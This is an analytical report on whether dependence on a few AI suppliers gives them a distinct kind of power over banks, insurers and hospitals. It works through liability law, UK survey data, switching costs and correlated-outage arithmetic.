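# Whether concentrated economic power from AI in finance and healthcare is a distinct kind of risk

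## Ordinary technological harm, economic power, and four tests of a distinct risk

Banks, insurers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applications, price policies, flag fraud, read scans and draft clinical notes. Most of them buy at least part of that AI from other firms. An *AI supplier* here means any firm that provides these institutions with models, computing or AI applications. Many of the applications run on a *foundation model*, a large AI model trained on broad data that many customers adapt to many tasks. Only a few firms develop the most capable foundation models.

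Some writers hold that this arrangement creates problems of control and accountability that differ in kind from the harm that faulty or misused technology causes. Others think the dangers are overstated and see an old problem of market power and systemic risk, which regulators already know how to handle. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how long a bank needs to change suppliers, and partly about what "distinct" means. It can mean distinct from a product defect or distinct from an ordinary monopoly, and a writer can easily prove the first and then claim the second.

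Finance and healthcare matter because banks, insurers and hospitals are *essential institutions*, meaning organisations whose services people cannot reasonably do without. Someone whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation can't leave as easily as they could delete a music app. They may have to wait months before another insurer will take them on.

### Harm that the law already knows how to repair

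*Ordinary technological harm* is injury traceable to a defective or misused product, and safety rules, liability and insurance exist to handle such injuries. These remedies require an identifiable defect or misuse, a victim, and a responsible party who then pays compensation or recalls the product. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quoted a Green member of the European Parliament who gave a simple example: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

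European legislators are now extending this model to software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes economic operators liable for damage that defective products cause to natural persons, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault. Cloud software counts as a product and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), and a court may presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence. In healthcare the directive covers software for diagnosis or treatment but, as Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out,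 not services generally. Italy has also adopted a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets people harmed by an AI system obtain evidence, benefit from a rebuttable presumption of causation, and sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

The EU directive leaves gaps. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a hospital that loses revenue when its supplier's software fails has to rely on its contract. The directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for lost money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade-press article, JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear such losses when an AI agent causes them.

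Such gaps are not proof of a new kind of risk. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about what was lost when the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and about how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of firms between a model's developer and its final user. These difficulties are real, but legislators can deal with them by writing a better liability rule, as Italy's have tried to do, whereas a risk that differs in kind would remain even under the better rule.

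### Power, wealth and market share

*Economic power* is the ability to set prices, access, terms or decisions for others who cannot easily go elsewhere. The difficulty of going elsewhere is the most important part of this definition.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to track who holds power over whom in AI. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, it treats power as a relation between two actors, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl describes this relation by A's *bases* of power (money, data, computing), A's *means* of using them, the *scope* of B's behaviour that A can affect, and the *degree* to which A changes the probability of each possible response. The paper adds what A gives up to exert influence and what B loses by complying or refusing.

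A bank might run its credit decisions on an outside model. The supplier's bases of power are the model and the data centres, and its means are raising the price, changing the contract terms or retiring an old version. The scope might be the range of loans the bank offers, and the bank's cost of refusal is the cost of switching to another supplier. The supplier's power therefore depends heavily on *substitutability*, meaning how quickly and at what cost a customer can replace a supplier.

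Kim and colleagues stress that bases of power have no effect on their own, and they list reducing power to resources such as money among the standard mistakes in measuring it. A supplier that is very rich or very large still has to keep its customers happy if they can leave within a week.

*Market concentration*, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, is a separate concept. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in percentage points. Three suppliers with 40, 30 and 30 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400, while a pure monopoly gives the maximum of 10,000. The index is the same whether customers can switch suppliers in a weekend or need two years, so concentration can indicate economic power but does not prove it. It can also miss power that exists. A vendor with 2 percent of the national market may have considerable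 power over a hospital that has kept its records in that vendor's format for fifteen years.

If power is a relation, the argument has to specify who holds power over whom. An AI supplier may hold power over an institution that depends on it, and AI may enlarge the institution's power over its own customers. Either can happen without the other. A supplier might impose harsher terms on a bank that then absorbs the cost, so borrowers never notice. A hospital chain might treat patients unfairly with software that its own staff wrote. Anyone who worries about suppliers controlling people's access to credit or care has to show that the supplier's terms pass through the institution and affect borrowers or patients. Neither evidence that banks depend on suppliers nor evidence that insurers treat patients badly establishes this.

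### Systemic risk, and harm without a fault

*Systemic risk* is the risk that a whole sector, rather than one firm, is impaired, with serious effects outside the sector. The idea comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it through the literature on bank runs and the 2008 crisis, and cites Kaufman and Scott's widely used definition, which contrasts breakdowns in an entire system with "breakdowns in individual parts or components". Schwarcz's later refinement describes one event setting off successive losses along a chain of institutions.

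The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, to mean a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues think this is a mistake, because an older or smaller model that is deeply embedded in many institutions can also cause systemic damage. They look instead for four features: large scale, collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures cascade. One way they think such damage can arise is through many critical services adopting the same model. This is an example of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many institutions make decisions with the same model or closely related ones.

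Systemic risk and economic power overlap but are different. An outage at a shared supplier could stop payments across a country without anyone exercising power, while a dominant supplier could overcharge every hospital for twenty years without causing a disruption. Financial regulators have built tools mainly for systemic risk. For example, a government can designate a supplier as a *critical third party*, subject to direct oversight, because its failure could threaten the financial system.

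Neither case fits easily into the older division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019) proposed a third category, structure. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is unethical use by people, most clearly when they act from malice. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, while a structural perspective looks further back, at how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people decide. The paper's historical example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On this account, the trains did damage while behaving "just as intended", though historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered.

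Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that a change in one person's conduct would have considerably reduced the risk of an accident or misuse, but would have left a structural risk much the same. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off. Their examples include monopolistic markets, since AI might bring increasing returns to scale, which would give big companies an advantage simply from being big. They raise this possibility in a single conditional clause and do not develop it.

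Two later comments give reasons to use the word "structural" carefully. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author treat structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. The fatal Uber crash of 2018, for example, was an accident with structural causes. Engineers had switched off an emergency brake partly because they were under pressure to make the car look good. Rohin Shah, replying to *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), observed that "structural" tends to suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

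That last connotation fits concentrated power badly, because when a supplier dictates terms, someone chose those terms. Replacing its managers with kinder ones may stop the immediate harm, but the next managers could use the same position to cause it again. Concentrated power is structural in that sense, but we can still hold someone responsible for how it is used.

### The argument in five premises

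Writers who think the risk distinct rarely set their case out in steps. Reconstructed, it runs as follows.

1. Essential institutions rely on AI for decisions that people cannot avoid.
2. Few firms control that AI, and they are hard to replace.
3. This gives those firms control over prices, access or decisions.
4. The people affected cannot hold them to account.
5. The remedies for ordinary technological harm do not repair this.

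The premises about reliance and replacement can be checked by counting, at least in principle. It is harder to show that they lead to control. A supplier gains control only if it can use an institution's dependence to change what the institution does. A hospital, for example, depends completely on its electricity company, but the company has no say in whom the hospital treats, and a regulator may set the price of electricity.

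In the fourth premise, *accountability* means a duty to explain a decision to someone who can challenge it and impose consequences. A customer-service line that can explain a refusal but do nothing about it does not provide accountability. Some philosophers would say that people without such recourse suffer domination, meaning they are subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used.

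The final premise is weaker than it may appear. Competition law or direct supervision might deal adequately with a dominant supplier even if product liability did nothing. The risk would then differ from ordinary technological harm, but the sceptics would still be right that existing regulation covers it.

### Four tests of distinctness

The four tests below are this report's own. No statute or court uses them, and someone else could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. A risk that passes a test looks less like ordinary technological harm.

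A system passes the *working-as-intended test* if the harm can occur when the system does what its makers and users want it to do. An exploding charger fails, but the railways of 1914 pass, as do fossil fuels, which warm the climate even when they burn as they should. These examples suggest that the test is easy to pass.

The *whole-and-parts test* is whether the risk to the whole is larger than the firm-level risks suggest. Suppose that each of ten banks has a 1 percent chance of losing its credit model on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten lose their models on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten rely on one supplier and lose their models only when it fails, the chance is 1 percent, even though each bank's risk officer sees the same 1 percent risk as before.

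The *perfect-remedy test* is whether the risk would survive perfect product safety and liability, meaning that engineers catch every defect, courts find everyone who misuses a system, and victims receive full compensation. This test bears most directly on the fifth premise. "Liability" must keep its ordinary meaning here, tied to defects and misuse, because a liability rule broad enough to cover overcharging would just be competition law.

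The *correction test* is whether the risk weakens the means of correcting it, such as rival suppliers, in-house expertise, regulators, courts and legislatures. A hospital that lets go of the staff who could run its wards without the supplier's software makes its next negotiation with that supplier harder, whereas a car recall doesn't make the next recall harder. Kim and colleagues also list shaping laws among the ways the technology sector influences governments. Of the four tests, this one matters most to the larger worry about extreme power concentration, in which a small group holds vast, unchecked power over everyone else.

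A risk can be distinct without being catastrophic or caused only by AI. A supplier that added three euros to the cost of every loan in a country, indefinitely, might pass several of the tests without ruining anyone. Whittlestone and her co-author classify more monopolistic markets as a "non-AI" risk partly caused by AI, because the eventual harm need not involve AI.

The tests also do not answer the sceptics' main point, since a railway company that owned the only line into a town in 1880 would have passed at least two of them. Another criterion is needed to distinguish the risk from ordinary market power, and Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use one in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They coded the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China, and decided when a rule about market structure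 counts as a rule about systemic AI risk. A rule about dependence on a few model or computing providers qualifies under three conditions. The risk must be able to impair all or part of a sector, with serious consequences for the real economy. It must come from the AI, "arising from the systems governed rather than from market structure at large". The rule must also direct an identified body to assess the risk or keep it under review.

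This rule sorts legal texts and is not offered as a general theory of risk. It is still a useful standard because it puts the burden of proof on those who claim a distinct risk, as the sceptics want. Very little law met it. Schwab and colleagues found only two risk-assessment provisions that provide for monitoring the market instead of the models, both from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. They found five that mention concentration of power, against 21 each for fundamental rights and cyber risk. The low count is weak evidence of neglect because general competition law applies to AI firms without mentioning AI, and a dataset of AI-specific rules leaves it out.

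### A refused loan, three times

A self-employed electrician asks her bank for €2,000 to repair her van. The bank uses an AI model to decide, and refuses.

In one version, a faulty model treats irregular income as no income and scores her as unemployed. The bank can find and correct the error, reconsider her application, and seek to recover its costs from the supplier under their contract. The EU's product liability directive won't help her because she has lost only money, so she needs lending rules, discrimination law or a working complaints desk. Those are still remedies for ordinary harm. An ordinary defect can also have systemic effects. If every bank had bought the same faulty model, the case would pass the whole-and-parts test as well.

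In another version, a branch manager who wants fewer small customers misuses a sound model by changing the cut-off score for her district. She is responsible, the bank can dismiss her, and a regulator can fine the bank. This version fails all four tests.

Now suppose that the model is accurate, nobody tampers with it, and every lender in the country buys it from the same supplier. A lender earns €60 on a loan of this size after funding costs and expected losses. The supplier then raises its price from €5 to €70 per loan. Lenders would now lose €10 on each small loan, so they stop making them. The model correctly scored the electrician as creditworthy, but the bank still refuses her, as does the bank across the street.

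There is no defect to recall and no careless engineer to sue, so the case passes the working-as-intended and perfect-remedy tests. It arguably passes the whole-and-parts test too, because each bank records only that it has dropped a minor product, and someone would have to look at all the banks together to see that nobody lends to people like her any more. The financial system as a whole is not in danger, so this isn't systemic risk. The correction test depends on details missing from the story, such as whether the lenders have kept analysts who could build a substitute and whether a regulator may inspect the supplier's terms.

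The case depends on lenders being unable to switch suppliers easily. If a second supplier offered a comparable model for €6 and a lender could move to it within a month, the price rise would fail and the electrician would get her loan.

A sceptic could also reply that the story would be the same if the AI supplier were a credit bureau with a file on every borrower and no competitor. That is correct, so the story as told would not meet the criterion of Schwab and colleagues. To meet it, a defender would have to show that the AI itself makes the supplier hard to leave. For example, a rival model might be too expensive to train, or the lenders might have rebuilt their work around this one and no longer have anyone who can check its scores. How close real banks and insurers are to that position depends on their contracts, how long a switch takes, and how many suppliers they could switch to.

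## Dependence on a few AI suppliers in banking and insurance

A bank that buys a fraud detector or a chatbot is usually the last customer in a long supply chain. Nvidia and a few other companies design the chips. Cloud firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train and run foundation models. They sell access through an *application programming interface* (API), a connection that lets a customer's software send the model a request and receive an answer. Other firms use these models to build applications, such as an assistant that reads insurance claims, and sell the applications to banks and insurers. A large bank may build its own application instead.

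Some companies operate at several points in the AI supply chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops models, while Microsoft and Amazon also sell other developers' models through their clouds. A bank that buys applications from five vendors may therefore depend on one model for all five without knowing it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among practitioners of how little firms may know about a model's design, changes in performance and update schedule. The Bank co-chairs the consortium with another regulator.

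The argument's first two premises are that essential institutions rely on AI for decisions people cannot avoid, and that the few firms controlling this AI are hard to replace. British financial regulators have collected figures relevant to both.

### What British financial firms reported

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that most of the detailed findings rest on those 105 and describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Both the respondents and the questions have changed since the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence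 in UK financial services* (2024), so a rise between the two surveys may partly reflect those changes.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of financial firms, AI vendors and 130 central banks and financial authorities. Only 24 percent of the authorities collected data on AI adoption in their industry, and 43 percent had no plans to start within two years, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

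Among the British respondents, 86 percent already use AI, up from 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56 percent of the reported systems.

However, the premise concerns decisions about people, and much of this AI is used for other things. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported that operations and IT accounted for about 31 percent of systems, and that no other area accounted for more than 11 percent. Firms rated only about 7 percent of their systems as highly material.

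The answers about AI agents, software that can carry out a series of actions towards a goal, show a similar pattern. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that four in five firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support people who then made the decision. Some 46 percent had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22 percent had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the next year.

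These answers are evidence against the claim that British banks have handed their decisions to agents, but they tell us less about older kinds of automation. A credit-scoring model, for example, isn't an agent. It produces a score, and the bank applies its own rule to that score to refuse an applicant. The Bank of England asked about automated decisions more broadly in 2024, and firms reported some automated decision-making in 55 percent of their uses of AI, but full autonomy in only 2 percent. Human approval can also involve little scrutiny. An employee who confirms two hundred recommendations a day has little time to examine each one, even with the authority to refuse it.

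Executives elsewhere expect faster change. Capgemini's *Financial institutions accelerate transition to multi-agent AI in drive for bottom-line value* describes a global survey of 1,100 senior managers. Three quarters of respondents thought agents would become a key part of dealing with customers within three years, particularly in account servicing, lending and underwriting, and product recommendations. But Capgemini is a consultancy that earns money from such projects, and the British firms' plans for the coming year are far more modest. In finance, the premise about reliance is therefore well supported for AI in general but only partly supported for decisions about customers.

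### How much of this AI comes from outside

Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of all reported systems in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. Their share of highly material systems rose from 35 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2026. Wraight put that figure in his headline, but highly material systems fell from 16 to 7 percent of all reported systems over the same two years.

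Between 2024 and 2026, highly material systems from outside suppliers fell as a share of all systems but rose in number. They made up 5.6 percent of all systems in 2024 (35 percent of the 16 percent that were highly material) and 3.7 percent in 2026 (53 percent of 7 percent). The share fell because firms added a great many minor systems. The total number of highly material systems also rose, and the outside share of them grew by half, so respondents in 2026 must have reported at least about 50 percent more highly material systems from outside suppliers than respondents in 2024. The number matters more than the share for judging dependence, because adding minor systems, such as tools that summarise meetings, doesn't make a bank safer.

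By the same calculation, about 17 percent of bought systems and 16 percent of home-built ones were highly material in 2024. By 2026 the figures were roughly 10 and 5 percent, so a bought system was nearly twice as likely as a home-built one to be highly material.

All these percentages are shares of systems, not firms, so firms with many systems count for more. According to Lewis Silkin, the top ten respondents accounted for 43 percent of all systems and 62 percent of the highly material ones. Wraight noted that almost half of the respondents reported ten systems or fewer. The 53 percent therefore mostly describes large institutions. A small insurer that has three systems and buys them all depends completely on outside suppliers but barely affects the overall percentage.

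Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. For systems developed in-house, 77 percent relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24 percent for outside systems. Legal 500 reports that 81 percent relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract for highly material outside systems. When the regulators asked about governance difficulties, 54 percent of respondents chose applying their usual model checks to vendor-supplied models. About 40 percent rated dependence on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63 percent expected to do so within one to three years.

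### How concentrated the suppliers are

The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 percent of the relationships firms reported with such providers, compared with 73 percent for cloud in 2024. The three largest providers of model APIs accounted for 54 percent, compared with 44 percent for models in 2024. The three largest data providers accounted for 33 percent in 2024.

A top-three share gives only a range for the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. The index is lowest when the three leaders are equal and the rest of the market consists of tiny suppliers, whose squared shares add almost nothing. For cloud, each leader would then have 26.3 percent, giving a minimum of about 2,080 (3 × 26.3²). The index is highest when one supplier has nearly all of the top-three share, which for models gives a maximum of about 2,920 (54²).

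| Suppliers | Year | Top-three share | Lowest possible index | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing | 2024 | 73% | 1,780 | 5,330 |
| Cloud and computing | 2026 | 79% | 2,080 | 6,240 |
| Models | 2024 | 44% | 650 | 1,940 |
| Models | 2026 | 54% | 970 | 2,920 |
| Data | 2024 | 33% | 360 | 1,090 |

Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The cloud market exceeds that threshold in 2026 regardless of how the three leaders' combined share is split among them, though it would not necessarily have exceeded the threshold of 2,500 that the agencies used from 2010 to 2023. The model market may or may not exceed 1,800, depending on the split. If the three leaders had 18 percent each, the index could be below 1,000, but if they had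 42, 6 and 6 percent, it would be above 1,800 regardless of the other suppliers' shares. Without the individual shares, the survey can't show whether the model market is highly concentrated.

The survey also counts relationships rather than revenue, so a bank that pays a cloud firm £50 million a year and a broker that pays it £5,000 would count equally. A competition authority would first decide which products are real alternatives, and it would weigh sales. The index here is therefore a rough comparison, not a finding about a legally defined market, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

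Global News reported that 69 percent of all respondents to the Cambridge survey, and 76 percent of those in the industry, relied on OpenAI. These figures are not market shares, because one firm can rely on several suppliers. If every bank used the same four suppliers equally, 100 percent of banks would rely on each supplier, but each would have only 25 percent of the market. The Cambridge figures show how many firms an abrupt change at OpenAI would affect, but not how badly, since some may use OpenAI's models only to draft emails.

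The Bank of England's expert panel on AI reported that concentration in AI is not unique, but that many organisations rely on a comparatively small number of providers and resources, according to *Bank of England*, an article in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung. The panel, which includes people from Amazon and Microsoft, expected the use of AI to develop faster than the ability to replace suppliers. If that is right, dependence could deepen without any supplier gaining market share.

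### Why a bank cannot simply change supplier

Moving a bank's service to another AI supplier is harder than replacing one API address with another, which a programmer can do in an afternoon. According to the trade association techUK (2026), the important factors are how deeply the service is built into the supplier's technology, how difficult a switch becomes under stress, and how long the bank would need to regain control of its operations. It adds that "substitution in theory does not mean substitution in practice". techUK represents technology companies, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

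Switching suppliers is difficult partly because a bank or insurer may have adapted its supplier's model using its own records of past loans or claims. It can usually take the records with it, but the adapted model stays on the supplier's computers, so it has to repeat the work on another model. Employees also write instructions to suit a particular model, and programmers connect that model to the customer database, the document archive and the payments system. A rival model may respond differently to the same instructions, so someone has to check each connection.

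Then the bank must *validate* the new model, which means testing independently that it works well enough for its purpose. Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide which claims to pay at once and which to investigate. Before changing models, it would want to run thousands of old claims through the new one, compare the results, check whether any groups of customers are treated worse, and have a separate team approve the change. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), an account of discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, suggests that validation is getting harder. Several participants said that the traditional approach, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, could not continue in its present form as generative AI spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring outcomes. Such tests might eventually make switching easier, since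 a bank could run the same tests on every supplier's model, but it would have to build them first.

The people who could do this work are scarce. Participants in the roundtables described a shortage of AI skills, and the consortium discussed how concentrated expertise and computing power could limit a firm's response when a widely used service is disrupted. One bank can normally hire specialists and rent spare computing power, but a hundred banks trying to leave the same supplier in the same week would have to compete for them.

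Contracts can make it easier or harder to leave an AI supplier. Lewis Silkin lists the terms that now receive the most attention in negotiations, including rights to audit the supplier, information about a model's limits, data protection, control over updates, and who pays when something goes wrong. A bank can reduce its dependence from the start by negotiating a long notice period and help with moving to another supplier, whereas committing to a minimum spend for five years increases it.

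The survey's direct evidence on this point covers only cloud services. Firms classified many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, and only a minority had tested their exit plans. An untested plan may still work, but the bank has no evidence of how long leaving the supplier would take, and the supplier's power depends on that time.

### Repricing, changing, restricting and withdrawing a model

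A supplier can raise its prices when its customers cannot easily leave. The Cambridge researchers named pricing shocks and supply disruptions among the risks of depending on OpenAI. Their warning is not evidence that a supplier has exploited its customers' dependence to raise prices, and AI prices have mostly fallen.

Changes to the model itself are better documented. Members of the AI Consortium discussed how little control firms may have over a vendor's updates, which often arrive at short notice. For example, a bank might approve a model after testing it on old applications, only for the supplier to replace it a few months later with a version that scores some of those applications differently. The new version may well be better on average, but the bank ran its tests on the old one, and the supplier decided when to replace it.

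Suppliers can also decide who receives a model. Global News reported that in April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that cybersecurity experts thought would pose serious challenges for banks with old technology, and kept it from the general public. There were good reasons for caution, since the model might find weaknesses in software faster than banks could repair them, but a private company was deciding which organisations could use it to examine their own defences. The episode is limited evidence of dependence, because Anthropic took away nothing that a bank already relied on.

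The clearest recent case of a supplier withdrawing access comes from outside finance. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. It proposed 12 November as the final day, giving Cursor about eleven weeks. Again, the supplier made the decision, not a government, and its reason was Cursor's change of ownership. SpaceX develops AI models that compete with OpenAI's.

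The withdrawal was not aimed at banks, but coding agents are among the types of agent that British financial firms use most. A bank whose programmers used OpenAI's models through Cursor could therefore lose that access because of a takeover in which it had no part. The bank could respond fairly easily, since Cursor offers models from other developers and programmers can change tools. An insurer that had to validate a new claims model would find an eleven-week deadline much harder to meet. This difference is more informative about dependence than the withdrawal itself.

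A customer loses the same service whether a supplier cuts it off by choice or on a government's orders, but in the second case the state is exercising the power, and the customer would have to challenge the state. Evidence for the third premise, that suppliers gain control over prices, access or decisions, therefore has to come from cases in which the supplier had a choice. The suppliers had a choice in the Mythos and Cursor decisions, but neither decision shows a supplier using its position to change whom a bank lends to or what an insurer covers.

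### Competition between suppliers and the cost of leaving one

People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to strong competition among model suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each held the technical lead at some point since 2023. Prices have also fallen more than a dominant supplier without serious competitors would be likely to allow. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that performs at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

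*Open-weight models* can reduce a bank's dependence on AI developers. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so a bank can download a copy and run it on computers it controls. The developer cannot later raise the price of that copy, alter it or take it back. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that such models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on average, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted in November that they had become more sophisticated since July. A bank may not need the best model to sort insurance claims. But it still needs chips or rented cloud computing to run an open model, and staff who can maintain it, so it may end up depending on a cloud firm instead.

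Today's prices may also not last, because suppliers have borrowed heavily to build data centres and may need to charge more if investors lose patience. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud firms were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. So far, though, prices have fallen, and a future rise is only a guess.

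A better reply to the sceptics is that suppliers can compete fiercely for new customers yet face little competition for existing ones, because it is costly for a bank to leave its supplier.

In the electrician's case, her lenders were paying €5 a loan for their scoring model when the supplier raised the price to €70. Suppose a rival offers an equally good model for €6 a loan, but a lender would have to spend €3 million once to connect it, test it and retrain staff. Suppose also that the lender would use the new model for five years, and that interest can be ignored.

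A large lender makes 100,000 small loans a year, or 500,000 over the five years. Switching suppliers therefore costs it €6 a loan, and it will leave if its present supplier charges more than €12 a loan. The supplier can't make it pay €70, so the electrician gets her loan.

A small lender makes 5,000 such loans a year, or 25,000 over five years, so the same switch costs it €120 per loan, or €3 million. It earns €60 on each loan before paying for the model, and would keep €54 of that with the rival's model. Over five years that comes to €1.35 million, less than half the cost of switching, so it doesn't switch. With its current model it would lose €10 on each loan, so it stops offering small loans, even though a cheaper model is on sale.

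The numbers are invented, and switching would probably cost a small lender less than a large one. But as long as part of the cost is fixed, switching will be more expensive for a small lender relative to its business. The most a supplier can charge a bank is roughly a rival's price plus the cost of switching, spread over the bank's business. Competition can lower the rival's price without lowering the cost of switching. Falling prices are therefore good evidence that banks pay less than they used to, but not that they could leave their suppliers.

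The example also supports the sceptics, because the electrician can borrow from the large lender even if the small one withdraws. To deprive her of credit, a supplier would need power over nearly all the lenders she could use, including those best able to leave the supplier. A bank that foresees the problem can also ask for a price cap before it signs, while suppliers are still competing for its business, though small firms have less to offer in return.

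Firms are already trying to make it easier to switch AI suppliers. According to Capgemini, 90 percent of the firms it surveyed used or planned to use *model routing*, in which software sends each task to whichever model does it best or most cheaply. A bank that has built and tested connections to three models can quickly move work among them. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, the FCA and the Bank published similar advice on using AI for cyber defence in September 2026, where coordinating software can reduce early dependence on one model or vendor. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reported that the FCA also expects firms to keep fallback options and to understand where they rely on a single model.

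Capgemini's 90 percent includes both firms that have such a system and firms that only intend to have one, and a firm that can route easy tasks may still be unable to move the important ones. Where such a system works, it would let a bank leave a supplier quickly, which the electrician's lenders could not do. techUK makes a related argument in a report that Wraight described, that British finance can keep control without owning its technology as long as it has capability and a choice of suppliers.

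Routing does less to reduce dependence on cloud providers. In the same Capgemini survey, 52 percent of banks and insurers preferred to have a large cloud firm govern their multi-agent systems. That firm would hold the access rules, the logs and the connections to the bank's data, even as the models became easier to replace. A bank could then replace OpenAI within a day but still need years to leave the cloud firm through which it buys OpenAI's models. Cloud services are already highly concentrated in the British figures, and most firms have yet to test an exit from their provider.

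## Shared outages and correlated errors

Relying on the same few AI suppliers would change the risk to banking or healthcare as a whole, even if no supplier ever exploited its customers' dependence. A failure at a common supplier can stop many institutions at once. A common model can also make the same mistake about the same person at every institution that uses it. An outage is obvious within minutes, but a wrongful rejection is harder to notice because the model keeps running and each lender sees only its own refusal.

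### How a common supplier changes the odds

Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 percent chance of losing its AI service at some point in a year. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, whether the banks have ten suppliers or one. But this average doesn't show whether failures happen singly or together. If failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* banks fail is C(10, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of ten. Summing this for *k* from 5 to 10 gives a chance of about 2.4 in 100 million that five or more fail in the same year. If all ten share a supplier and fail only when it does, the chance is 1 in 100, about 400,000 times higher.

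A big supplier may well be more reliable than ten small ones, so suppose that the shared one fails only a tenth as often.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per year | Chance that any bank fails | Chance that five or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate suppliers, 1% each | 0.1 | 9.6% | 0.0000024% |
| One shared supplier, 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| One shared supplier, 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

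Expected failures fall by 90%, but a joint failure is still about 40,000 times more likely than with ten independent suppliers. The shared supplier could fail only about once in 40 million years if joint failures were to be as rare as they are with independent suppliers.

Each bank still has a good reason to choose the shared supplier, because its own risk falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Whether the country gains depends on how quickly harm grows with the number of banks that are down. If harm is proportional to that number, the shared supplier is ten times better. If harm grows with the square, so that ten banks being down does a hundred times as much harm as one, the two arrangements are almost equal (an expected harm of 0.109 with separate suppliers and 0.1 with the shared one). If it grows with the cube, the shared supplier is about eight times worse. Harm probably grows faster than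 in proportion, because customers of one bank that is down can often pay from another account or borrow from a relative, which they can't do if every bank is down, but how much faster is a guess.

The comparison also flatters the separate suppliers, since real banks share power grids and telephone networks and never fail quite independently.

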